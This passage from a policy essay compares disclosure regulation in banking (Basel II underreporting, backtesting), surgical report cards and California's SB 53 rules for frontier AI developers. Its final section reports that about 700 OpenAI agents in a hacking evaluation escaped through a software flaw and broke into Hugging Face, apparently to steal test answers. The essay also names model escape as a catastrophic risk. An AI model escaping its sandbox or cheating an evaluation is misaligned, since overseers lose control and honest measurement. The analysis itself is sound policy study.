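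The bank and the supervisor disagree because shareholders do not bear all the losses. In the paper's example, a bank owes its creditors 1 and has 1 in cash plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project's chance of success depends on which of four equally likely conditions holds.

| Condition | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Total gain | Shareholders' gain |
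|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In condition 2, the project fails 60% of the time, and creditors then recover only 0.3 of their 1. Creditors bear an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so shareholders gain 0.22 on average even though the project as a whole loses 0.2. Shareholders therefore want to invest in conditions 2 and 4, while the supervisor, which also counts the creditors, wants the investment only in condition 4.

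The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the condition exactly, a rough one that shows only whether it is condition 1, or both. Suppose the supervisor always finds every model. If the bank builds the detailed one, it can invest only in condition 4, and its shareholders expect 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If it builds only the rough one, the supervisor permits the project whenever condition 1 is ruled out, because the average total gain in the other three is positive. Shareholders then expect 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6) = 0.185, so the bank deliberately builds only the rough model. The expected total gain under that choice is 0.05.

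If the supervisor never monitors the bank, the bank builds both models, shows the rough one and uses the detailed one to avoid condition 3, where its own shareholders would lose. The expected total gain rises to 0.10. With these numbers, occasional monitoring raises it further, to about 0.12 when the chance of discovery is about 36%. Above that, the bank stops building the detailed model.

If the bank owes only 0.8, however, the supervisor should always look. Shareholders would bear the whole loss of 0.2 in condition 3, so the bank builds the detailed model even though the supervisor will see it. The expected total gain is then 0.15, the best possible.

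So strong monitoring is harmless when the bank has a lot to gain from good information. Leitner and Yilmaz show that it is also the best policy when the bank has very little to gain, but not always in between. A second, hypothetical example shows why. The total gains in the four conditions are now −6, −3, −2 and 10, and shareholders would profit from the project in every condition except the third. Adding up the four conditions, there are three possible outcomes:

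- If the bank has only the rough model, the project goes ahead in conditions 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 5.
- If the bank has a detailed model that the supervisor does not find, the project goes ahead in conditions 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 1. The supervisor permits this because it knows that the bank will avoid condition 3 and that the total is still positive.
- If the supervisor finds the detailed model, the project goes ahead only in condition 4, for a total of 10.

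Suppose shareholders gain 1 in condition 2 but forgo it if the supervisor finds the detailed model. The model lets them avoid their loss in condition 3. The bank therefore builds it only if that loss is at least the chance of discovery times the gain of 1.

| Shareholders' loss in condition 3 | Highest chance of discovery at which the bank builds the detailed model | Total gain at that chance | Total gain if discovery is certain |
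|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 7.3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.9 | 5 |

In the last row, the bank would build a detailed model only if the supervisor almost never looked at it. The bank would then use the model mostly for its own benefit, so the supervisor does better by looking at everything and accepting that the bank will know less.

An AI developer's decision to test follows a similar pattern. In the earlier example, a duty to report prevented testing only when the developer's own loss from a fault was neither very small nor very large. The case for restraint applies to that middle range, but a regulator would struggle to tell which developers are in it.

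Leitner and Yilmaz find that banks produce more information when outsiders already have accurate models, because the banks then gain less from staying ignorant. If the same holds for AI, tests by public bodies could encourage private testing as well as replace some of it.

The supervisor in the theory permits or bans an investment but does not set capital requirements, so the theory fits a decision to release an AI model more closely than it fits bank regulation. It also assumes that the supervisor can commit to not looking, which may be hard to sustain after an accident.

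### What German banks reported

Basel II, an international agreement, let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Earlier rules put loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed requirement, which gave banks a reason to choose the riskiest and best-paying loans in each group. Germany introduced the new rules in 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the main study of the reform adopted them, because the models were expensive to build and maintain, but these banks made about half of the loans.

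*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on the slow introduction of the new rules. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under the new rules and others under the old. The bank reported a default probability for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital requirement. The study uses data from 2008 to 2012 in the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

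Many firms borrow from more than one bank, and each bank has to estimate the probability that the firm will default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. For a loan with the median estimate, correcting this gap would raise required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
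|---|---|---|
| Average reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that banks reported as safer therefore defaulted slightly more often. The financial crisis cannot easily explain this, because the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

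Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the true risk. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The supervisors did not see interest rates, so they could not have made this comparison.

The gap between reported and actual default rates was widest where underreporting reduced required capital the most. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with the default probability for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported probabilities, banks reported an average of 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. In the riskiest quarter, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities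 for the same firm. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The errors were concentrated in new loans. Banks did not lower the estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. By 2010, the estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Supervisors had approved the models, but some inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, are a matter of judgement, and a loan officer can leave out bad news.

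Competition between banks for borrowers could explain part of the gap. The bank whose model gives the lowest risk estimate for a borrower is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the winning estimates would be too low on average even if every bank was honest. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the higher interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk.

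The approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default than the models still awaiting approval, even though they understated the level of risk. A supervisor that knew about the bias could have scaled the estimates up and still used the models' ranking of borrowers. But the capital formula used the estimates as reported, so the bias directly reduced banks' protection against losses.

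It is unclear whether the reform reduced welfare. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have benefited borrowers. Behn and colleagues did not weigh this possible benefit against the increased danger of bank failures. Their evidence also concerns what banks reported, not how much they chose to find out, so it does not test Leitner and Yilmaz's theory.

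### A more favourable result from later years

More recent data reflect better on banks' models. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with actual defaults on loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. On average, the reported default probabilities were 1.5 times the actual default rate, so banks overstated the risk. This is a staff paper and does not represent the European Banking Authority's official views.

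Some banks understated the probability of default, although the average does not show this. At the bottom tenth of the range, reported probabilities were only about half the actual default rate. These understatements matter because one bank's excess capital cannot cover another's losses.

To find such cases, the study tested each *rating grade*, a group of borrowers to whom a bank assigns a similar default probability. Some defaults above the forecast could be bad luck, so a grade fails only if its default rate reaches

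$$p^* = PD + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{PD(1-PD)}{n}},$$

where $PD$ is the reported probability and $n$ is the number of borrowers. If defaults were independent, a correct forecast would fail about 5% of the time. With a forecast of 0.83% and an actual rate of 0.92%, a grade with 500 borrowers passes easily, because the threshold is 1.50%. With 50,000 borrowers the threshold is 0.90%, and the same forecast fails.

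Grades covering 16.7% of the money lent failed this test. But defaults are not independent, since a recession hits many borrowers at once and one bad year often follows another. After correcting for this, Casellina and colleagues put the share at around 3%. Raising the failing forecasts to a prudent level would lower the banks' main capital ratio, which averaged 15.7%, by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

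This does not overturn the German result, because the later study covers different loans in a different period and has no comparison group of estimates that did not affect capital. Public support during the pandemic may also have kept defaults low for a time. Still, the share of lending that failed the simple test fell from 23.2% in 2017 to 12.1% in 2024. Casellina and colleagues think this was probably due to better data and larger safety margins in the forecasts. Letting firms measure their own risk therefore does not inevitably lead to underreporting.

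Calculating failure rates requires only the forecast, the number of borrowers and the number of defaults in each grade, which EU banks have had to report in a standard form since 2021. These figures can show that a bank's forecasts are too low without anyone having to understand its model, so disclosing a small part of the private information can be enough if it is the right part.

### Restricting the model or auditing it

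*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to regulate lenders whose models for predicting defaults are too complicated for the regulator to understand. In the paper's theory, the regulator can see only a simplified description of a lender's model. It can limit lenders in advance to models simple enough to be fully transparent, such as a formula with ten variables. Or it can allow any model, inspect the simplified description afterwards and punish a lender that fails the audit.

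A complicated model is easier to distort but can adapt better to new information. They conclude that the regulator should not restrict models in advance as long as the distortion is small relative to the uncertainty about future conditions.

In a simple example, next year's default rate will be either 2% or 6%, with equal probability, and the lender will learn which before it finishes its model. An extreme restriction would make the lender forecast 4% whatever it learns, so the forecast would always be wrong by two percentage points. If the regulator instead lets the lender choose, and the lender understates the rate by one point, it will forecast 1% or 5%, an error of one point. The restriction is better if the lender would understate the rate by more than two points. An audit that limits the understatement strengthens the case for leaving the lender free to choose.

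Blattner and colleagues also conclude that a regulator learns most from a description of the parts of a model that the firm has a reason to distort. Many tools for explaining complicated models instead try to reproduce their average behaviour as closely as possible. If a lender gains by understating the risk of one kind of borrower, for example, the regulator should ask how the model treats those borrowers, even if they have little effect on its overall accuracy. A targeted audit can achieve the ideal result when the firm's motives differ from the regulator's in only a few respects and the description is detailed enough to cover them all.

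In the German data, banks had the most to gain from understating the risk of their safest loans. The error on this risk was only about 0.5 percentage points, which an audit of average accuracy might have treated as minor, but these loans accounted for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion in missing capital. For an AI developer, the equivalent of these loans would be the results that could delay a release, such as tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, rather than an average score over many harmless tasks. If the regulator requests specific results, however, the firm knows what will be examined and can move the risk somewhere else.

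The theory supports targeted audits, but the 2021 version of the paper leaves out its empirical findings, which the data provider was still reviewing. The paper also does not cover a regulator that misjudges the firm's motives and so audits the wrong things.

If a supervisor judged a lender only by how many of its loans default, an honest lender could fail the assessment because of a recession. To protect itself, it might turn away every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid. Judging by defaults would still be simpler than auditing the lender's model.

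Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that a rule can apply to the finished model before anyone uses it. A regulator can then test how the model would behave in a recession without waiting for one. This is less rigid than restricting the model's inputs in advance, and it does not punish the firm for bad luck. The regulator can check compliance before anything goes wrong, which can prevent harm, or only afterwards, which saves money on inspections. Inspecting a complicated model takes more skill and data than counting bad outcomes, so Gillis and colleagues do not claim that it is always worthwhile. The argument for checking first is much stronger when the harm is irreversible.

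### Asking for the errors first

Firms often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, for instance by teaching loan applicants how to look more creditworthy than they are. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* accepts that these concerns are sometimes real but warns that firms can also use them to hide choices that serve their own interests. It proposes starting with the *error profile*, which gives the rates of each kind of error and how they differ between groups of people, because disclosing it carries little of either risk.

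Suppose two lenders each assess 1,000 applicants and get 100 of them wrong. The first rejects 50 people who would have repaid and accepts 50 who default, while the second rejects 95 and accepts 5. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the second lender has reduced its own losses by turning away more applicants who would have repaid. A competitor or dishonest applicant cannot tell from these figures which variables either lender uses, so the figures are of little help to them.

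Under the article's proposal, a lopsided profile or a large difference between groups would create a presumption that the firm has to disclose more, but would not prove wrongdoing. The firm could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. Later disclosures could include the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices, and some might go only to a regulator or a court. The first disclosure would thus help show which further ones are worth the burden.

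An AI developer's error profile could show how often its safeguards let harmful requests through and how often they block harmless ones. An attacker would learn much less from these rates than from a description of the requests that succeeded. Asking for the rates broken down by hazard would also be a targeted request in Blattner and colleagues' sense, because a developer has the strongest reason to understate the dangerous failures.

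The proposal has two practical difficulties. Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Also, if a bad first report leads to further demands, the firm has a reason to make that report look good, so a regulator would need some control over the test as well as access to the totals.

### Rare disasters leave no track record

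These methods work for banks because loans default often. The average rating grade in the European study had 3,670 borrowers and 63 defaults a year, so an overly optimistic forecast soon becomes apparent. Catastrophes caused by AI are rare, and a regulator cannot wait for enough of them to test a developer's forecast.

Suppose developers report that each of 50 models in use has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true figure is 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.5% at the reported risk and about 61% at the true risk. One year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about whether the reports are wrong by a factor of 100. Ten years of observation would probably reveal the error, but only because there would be a 99% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time.

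Some AI failures are common enough that a regulator could compare a developer's forecasts with what happened, as in banking. The developer could forecast how often users will get past its safeguards, or how often its model will exceed its instructions. A developer that was repeatedly too optimistic about small failures would deserve less trust about large ones. However, a good record on small failures would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that ordinary use never reveals.

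The German study's comparison of two banks' risk estimates for the same firm would also be hard to reproduce for AI, because usually only the developer can estimate the risk of its own unreleased model. A regulator could create a second estimate by giving outside evaluators the access they need to test that model.

Even in banking, the problem is worst where bad outcomes are rare. German banks' estimates were furthest from the truth, in relative terms, for loans that seldom default. Behn and colleagues note that Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, said in 2014 that the probability of default is hard to assess for such loans.

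## Heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

The German banking study showed that banks understated their risks, but it did not show whether the reform reduced welfare. For heart surgery, a group of economists tried to measure the welfare effect of partial disclosure directly and concluded that it was negative.

The disclosure rule covered bypass operations, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rate of bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

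A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who take hard cases, so both states adjusted for how ill the patients were. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe the data behind New York's adjustment. Hospitals report which of roughly 40 conditions each patient has, such as diabetes or kidney failure, and a statistical model uses these to predict the patient's risk of dying in hospital. In Cutler and colleagues' version, the adjusted rate is

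$$\frac{\text{actual death rate}}{\text{predicted death rate}} \times \text{state average},$$

so a hospital whose patients die exactly as often as predicted gets the state average.

Publishing these rates could help patients and their doctors find better surgeons, and it gives surgeons a reason to improve. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns more than the records contain, such as how advanced the patient's diabetes is. Surgeons can use this private information to improve their rates by choosing which patients to operate on.

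### A better score without better surgery

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, and the model predicts a 5% risk of death for each. The surgeon can see that the risk is really 2% for half and 8% for the other half. If she operates on everyone, 10 patients die, as predicted, and her adjusted rate equals the state average of 2.5%.

If the surgeon turns away the sicker half of her patients, 2 of the remaining 100 die, compared with the 5 the model predicted, and her adjusted death rate drops to 1%. If the patients she turned away have a 16% risk of death without the operation, 16 of them die instead of 8, and total deaths rise from 10 to 18.

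More detailed records would prevent this. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid very sick patients even if the records were complete. One is that a weak surgeon's results probably differ most from a good surgeon's on difficult cases, so he can seem like a better surgeon by taking easy ones.

Luck also affects each surgeon's figures, because they cover few operations. A surgeon who performs 100 operations, each with a 3% risk of death, would expect three deaths but has about an 8% chance of six or more. An operation with a 20% risk adds roughly eight times as much random variation (measured by variance) as one with a 2% risk, even if both risks are predicted exactly. A surgeon who fears a bad published result therefore has reason to avoid the riskier operation.

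Surgeons have admitted to selecting patients this way. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards. In another survey, described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome the state did not publish. Neither survey shows how many patients went without an operation, or whether they were worse off.

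### What happened to heart attack patients

Dranove and colleagues used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. They followed about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients, many of whom were candidates for a bypass, because studying only people who had a bypass would miss everyone surgeons turned away. A heart attack is an emergency, so published death rates should have almost no effect on who arrives at a hospital with one.

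Researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with the change in other states over the same period. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

The patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were increasingly healthy beforehand. Their average medical spending before surgery fell by 7% from 1990 to 1994, while it barely changed in all other states. Heart attack patients did not become healthier in the two states or elsewhere. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards reduced the average severity of illness among patients who had bypass surgery by about 4% to 5%.

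The table gives the estimated effects in the year after a heart attack, in percentage points except for spending. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack.

| Outcome within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Hospital spending | about +3% | about +6% |
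| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.15 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.4 | +0.35 |

Angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery from the inside, is the main alternative to bypass surgery. The fall in its use is statistically significant only for sicker patients. Neither change in deaths is significant in these estimates. Dranove and colleagues did find a significant increase of 0.8 points in deaths among sicker patients when they assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, once surgeons' names were public.

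The extra bypasses therefore went almost entirely to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients did much worse and had more admissions for heart failure. For comparison, the rate of heart failure admissions among all heart attack patients was 9.4% in 1994.

The drop in angioplasties cannot explain all of this harm, because for every hundred sicker patients there were 1.5 fewer angioplasties but 2.1 more heart failure admissions. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care also contributed. Patients in both groups became less likely to have an angioplasty within a day of arriving at the hospital.

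The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, as their supporters expected. Patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they were, and teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough proxy for high quality, received sicker heart attack patients than before. This happened alongside harmful selection, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

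### How the study judges welfare

Putting a money value on health is difficult, so Dranove and colleagues avoid it where they can. They conclude that a policy reduces welfare if it raises costs and worsens health, and that it raises welfare if it lowers costs and improves health. They would need to weigh one against the other only if costs and health both rose or both fell.

Across all heart attack patients, spending rose by about 4% and heart failure admissions rose by 0.5 percentage points. Both changes are for the worse, so Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. The effect on the welfare of healthier patients alone is unclear, because spending on them rose but some of their outcomes improved slightly. The conclusion does not include an estimate of the size of the overall welfare loss. It also leaves out patients outside the Medicare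 data and any value that people place on being able to choose a surgeon.

Only two states had these report cards, so something else that changed in those states could have caused the results. Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing the two states only with nearby Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. In this comparison, sicker patients' bypass rate was about 1 percentage point lower and their angioplasty rate about 2 points lower, and their rate of heart failure admissions still rose by about 1.5 points. The increase in average spending was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

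The evidence that the report cards reduced welfare is weaker in another check, which allows for the possibility that New York and Pennsylvania were already on a different trend. Sicker patients still do worse, with about 1.6 points more heart failure admissions. But for all patients together, the increase in heart failure admissions almost disappears, repeat heart attacks fall by 0.2 points, and the rise in spending is not statistically significant. On these estimates, the report cards helped healthier patients at the expense of sicker ones, and total welfare may not have fallen.

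Dranove and colleagues explain the weaker spending result by pointing out that a trend of this kind is hard to separate from the effect of a policy that starts partway through the period. The harm to sicker patients is therefore better established than the loss of total welfare.

### Evidence that care improved

Earlier research on New York was much more positive. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) also used Medicare data in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US health agency, they found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. These figures are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

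Peterson and colleagues also looked for signs that New York's surgeons had turned patients away. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports that, among elderly New Yorkers who had bypass surgery, the share who had it in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and that heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. This is good evidence against a general loss of access. But access can improve on average while getting worse for the sickest patients, and most of the study period was before New York published results for individual surgeons.

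When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they too found that deaths fell by about one percentage point within a year. They attribute this to the healthier mix of patients. Massachusetts had no report cards, yet a 1997 study that Cutler and colleagues cite found no significant difference between its fall in bypass deaths and New York's from 1990 to 1992, which also casts doubt on how much the report cards achieved.

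Cutler and colleagues studied New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999 rather than comparing states. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having significantly more deaths than average, the hospital lost about 5 bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's total. All of the loss was among patients with a below-average predicted risk. The hospital's adjusted death rate, which had averaged 3.8% before the announcement, fell by 1.2 percentage points. Hospitals that the state identified as unusually good did not gain a significant number of patients.

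Patient selection alone doesn't easily explain these results, since a hospital turning away visibly sick patients would have lost high-risk cases. But some of the improvement may be a return to normal after an unlucky period. The hospitals could also have turned away patients who were sicker than their records suggested, which would lower the adjusted rate as in the 200-patient example.

Both studies could be right. If every hospital in New York became more cautious with very sick patients, comparing New York with other states would show the change, but comparing hospitals within New York would not. The worst hospitals could still have improved relative to the rest.

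Surgeons may improve for reasons other than fear of losing patients. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that surgeons in Pennsylvania responded to learning how their performance compared with their peers'. He estimates that this response was four times as large as their response to profit incentives.

*Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) concludes from two studies that report cards affect both quality and the selection of patients only when they are public. If so, a state that sent the results only to surgeons, instead of publishing them, would avoid the harm from patient selection but lose the improvement in quality. Kolstad's result suggests that surgeons might respond to a confidential report, but it does not test this directly because Pennsylvania's report cards were public.

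### What changed later

Dranove and colleagues had data from at most the first four years of the report cards, and they caution that the long-run benefits could be large, because some surgeons might stop doing bypasses while others invest in their skills. There is some evidence that weak surgeons left. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. It found no link between performance and later market share, so patients seem to have used the report cards less than participants in the AI experiment used accuracy scores.

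*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that systematic reviews find mostly better outcomes and possibly fewer deaths with public reporting, but the studies differ so much that this conclusion is uncertain. Most of the research concerns heart patients in North America.

Concern about selection persists. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* looked at patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. In states with public reporting, these patients received mechanical support less often and were more likely to die in hospital. Among those who had had a heart attack, support was also less common in reporting states, but deaths did not differ significantly. The comparison does not show that reporting caused either difference.

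More detailed risk adjustment can reduce the reward for selection, but surgeons still face the risk of bad luck. Two other changes attack the problem more directly:

- **Report on everyone with an illness.** If a hospital's figures covered all its heart attack patients, refusing to operate on one would not remove that patient from the figures. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there. Heart failure admissions fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. But these report cards used less detailed records, which Dranove and colleagues thought were unlikely to have had much effect, so the fall could have another cause.
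- **Report on hospitals instead of surgeons.** Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that hospital figures may encourage surgeons to pass each patient to the colleague best suited to the case. Figures for individual surgeons may instead encourage them to avoid risky patients.

### When only part of the work is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain the more general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, and those imperfectly. If attending to one task makes it harder to attend to another, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well.

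Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Suppose the value of a teacher's work is the square root of the hours spent on tested skills times the hours spent on untested ones, such as curiosity. On a fixed salary, she willingly works 10 hours and divides them equally, which produces a value of 5. With a bonus for test scores, she works 17 hours and spends 16 of them on tested skills. The scores rise, but the value of her work falls to 4, which leaves her pupils worse off.

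A report card can influence surgeons through their reputations much as a wage would. Surgeons can also choose their patients, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort does not include. In either case, the harm depends on how much the unmeasured part of the work matters and how easily people can neglect it. If better work on the measured task also improves the others, the measure can help with all of them.

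AI developers might likewise select their customers. If a law made them publish the number of serious incidents involving their models, they might refuse to serve hospitals or emergency services, where errors are more likely to be serious but a good model could also do the most good. This is conjecture, and the surgery studies are not evidence for it. To check, a regulator would have to follow all the organisations that sought access, including those refused, much as Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients whether or not they had an operation.

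## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier AI developers

California requires AI developers to report their most serious incidents, but the state's annual summary of those reports will leave out the companies' names. Customers won't be able to use it to compare developers the way heart patients could compare surgeons. Developers therefore have less reason to turn away risky customers than if the summary named them, but also less reason to improve.

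The requirement is part of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

### Which developers and risks the Act covers

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to *frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

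The Act is concerned with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
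- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes many harms. A model that gives slightly harmful medical advice to millions of people poses no catastrophic risk under the Act, because no single incident is large enough. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers also poses no catastrophic risk under the Act if the criminal directs the attack himself.

### Public, confidential and private information

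A large developer's information falls into three layers.

| Who receives it | What it contains | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Always online, with a review at least once a year |
| The public | A transparency report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | By the time of release |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
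| The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Nobody outside the company | Full assessments, redacted passages and anything the developer has not assessed | Never |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need to include only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

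Among other things, the framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, when it uses outside testers and how it protects the model from theft. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers set their own thresholds for danger, so two developers can describe the same result differently.

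Suppose two developers each have a model that completes a dangerous cyberattack in 6% of test runs. The developer with a 5% threshold reports that its model exceeded it, while the developer with a 10% threshold reports that its model did not. The more cautious developer looks worse, and a summary may omit the figures that explain why.

Large developers also have to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. A developer that promises to run ten named tests before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate testing".

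Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These descriptions let readers tell a redacted result from a test that never took place, which partly solves a problem with disclosure unravelling. But a developer can leave a result out of a summary without redacting anything.

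Amendments of 5 September 2025 created the Act in its present form, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the law. In the final version, assessments of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services as confidential summaries, which the Act exempts from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot request them.

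Lawmakers said they made this information confidential because publishing it could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair, but confidentiality also prevents independent experts from pointing out weak assessments, so the office has to recognise them without help.

The Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. This could discourage testing, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The framework limits the problem, because developers must explain in it how they assess internal use and must by law follow it. But they still decide how much testing to promise.

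### What the state can do with a bad report

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document, conceals a reportable incident, violates its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. That is less than a day's revenue for any large developer, since even the smallest takes in about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

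A developer does not break the rule against false statements if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, an honest mistake could lead to a penalty, so developers would have a reason to publish as little as possible. But the exception also protects a developer that sincerely and reasonably underestimates its model's dangers.

The Attorney General usually needs evidence from inside the company to show that a statement was false. The Act helps by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has no duty to report that danger.

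California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, and can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office test a model, demand the full assessment behind a summary (as EU regulators can) or stop a release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the law has no mechanism for independent verification.

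Without these powers, regulators can do less with the reports. In the earlier example with two hazards, a report on the cyber hazard raised expected welfare from 10 to 18 because the regulator could block dangerous models. If the regulator cannot block anything, the same report leaves expected welfare at 10 unless someone else, such as the developer or the legislature, acts on it.

### What developers filed in the first year

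There is almost no public evidence of what developers have filed in confidence. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

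Her remark does not show that developers broke the law. They may have had nothing to report, or may have filed reports she had not seen.

### The Hugging Face attack

The hearing was about an attack, carried out by about 700 AI agents, that tested the reporting rules. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, could hack. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

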